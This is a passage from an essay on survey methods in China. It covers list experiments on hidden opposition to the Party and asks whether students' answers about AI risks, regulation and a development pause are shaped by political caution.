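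Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, used this method in China. Over 90% of respondents supported the Party when asked directly, compared with between 50% and 70% in the list experiments. They treat the list figures as an upper limit, since some respondents may not trust even a list to hide their views. On this evidence, direct questions overstate support for the Party.

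### Whether AI risk is a sensitive subject

Subtracting 30 points from every Chinese survey about AI would be wrong, because saying that a chatbot is useful is much less political than judging the Party. In the student survey, 27% picked surveillance or loss of privacy as their first choice of AI risk, more than picked any other. That is a somewhat sensitive answer in a country with so many state cameras, although the question didn't say who was doing the watching. It suggests that many students weren't just trying to please the authorities.

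The politically safe answer also depends on the question. Agreeing that AI might escape human control now means agreeing with Xi, so fear could make people sound more worried than they are. Supporting government regulation is safe too, which may slightly raise the 85% support among students, but 70% of Americans supported it without that pressure.

A pause has become more sensitive to discuss because Chinese officials have dismissed American calls to slow down. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) attributed those calls to a wish to keep control of the market. If a new survey found that student support for a pause had fallen from 35% to 20%, some students might have changed their minds and others might have become more careful about what they said. A list experiment with 1,000 students would probably be too small to separate the two effects.

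The most sensitive question on this subject is whether a particular company tests its models properly. Staff in any country would have reason to be careful, because they could lose their jobs for answering. A list experiment would not help much, because at a lab with 300 researchers the margin of error would be about 20 points even if all of them took part. An ordinary anonymous staff survey would be more practical, but the company would have to allow it and the staff would have to believe it was anonymous.
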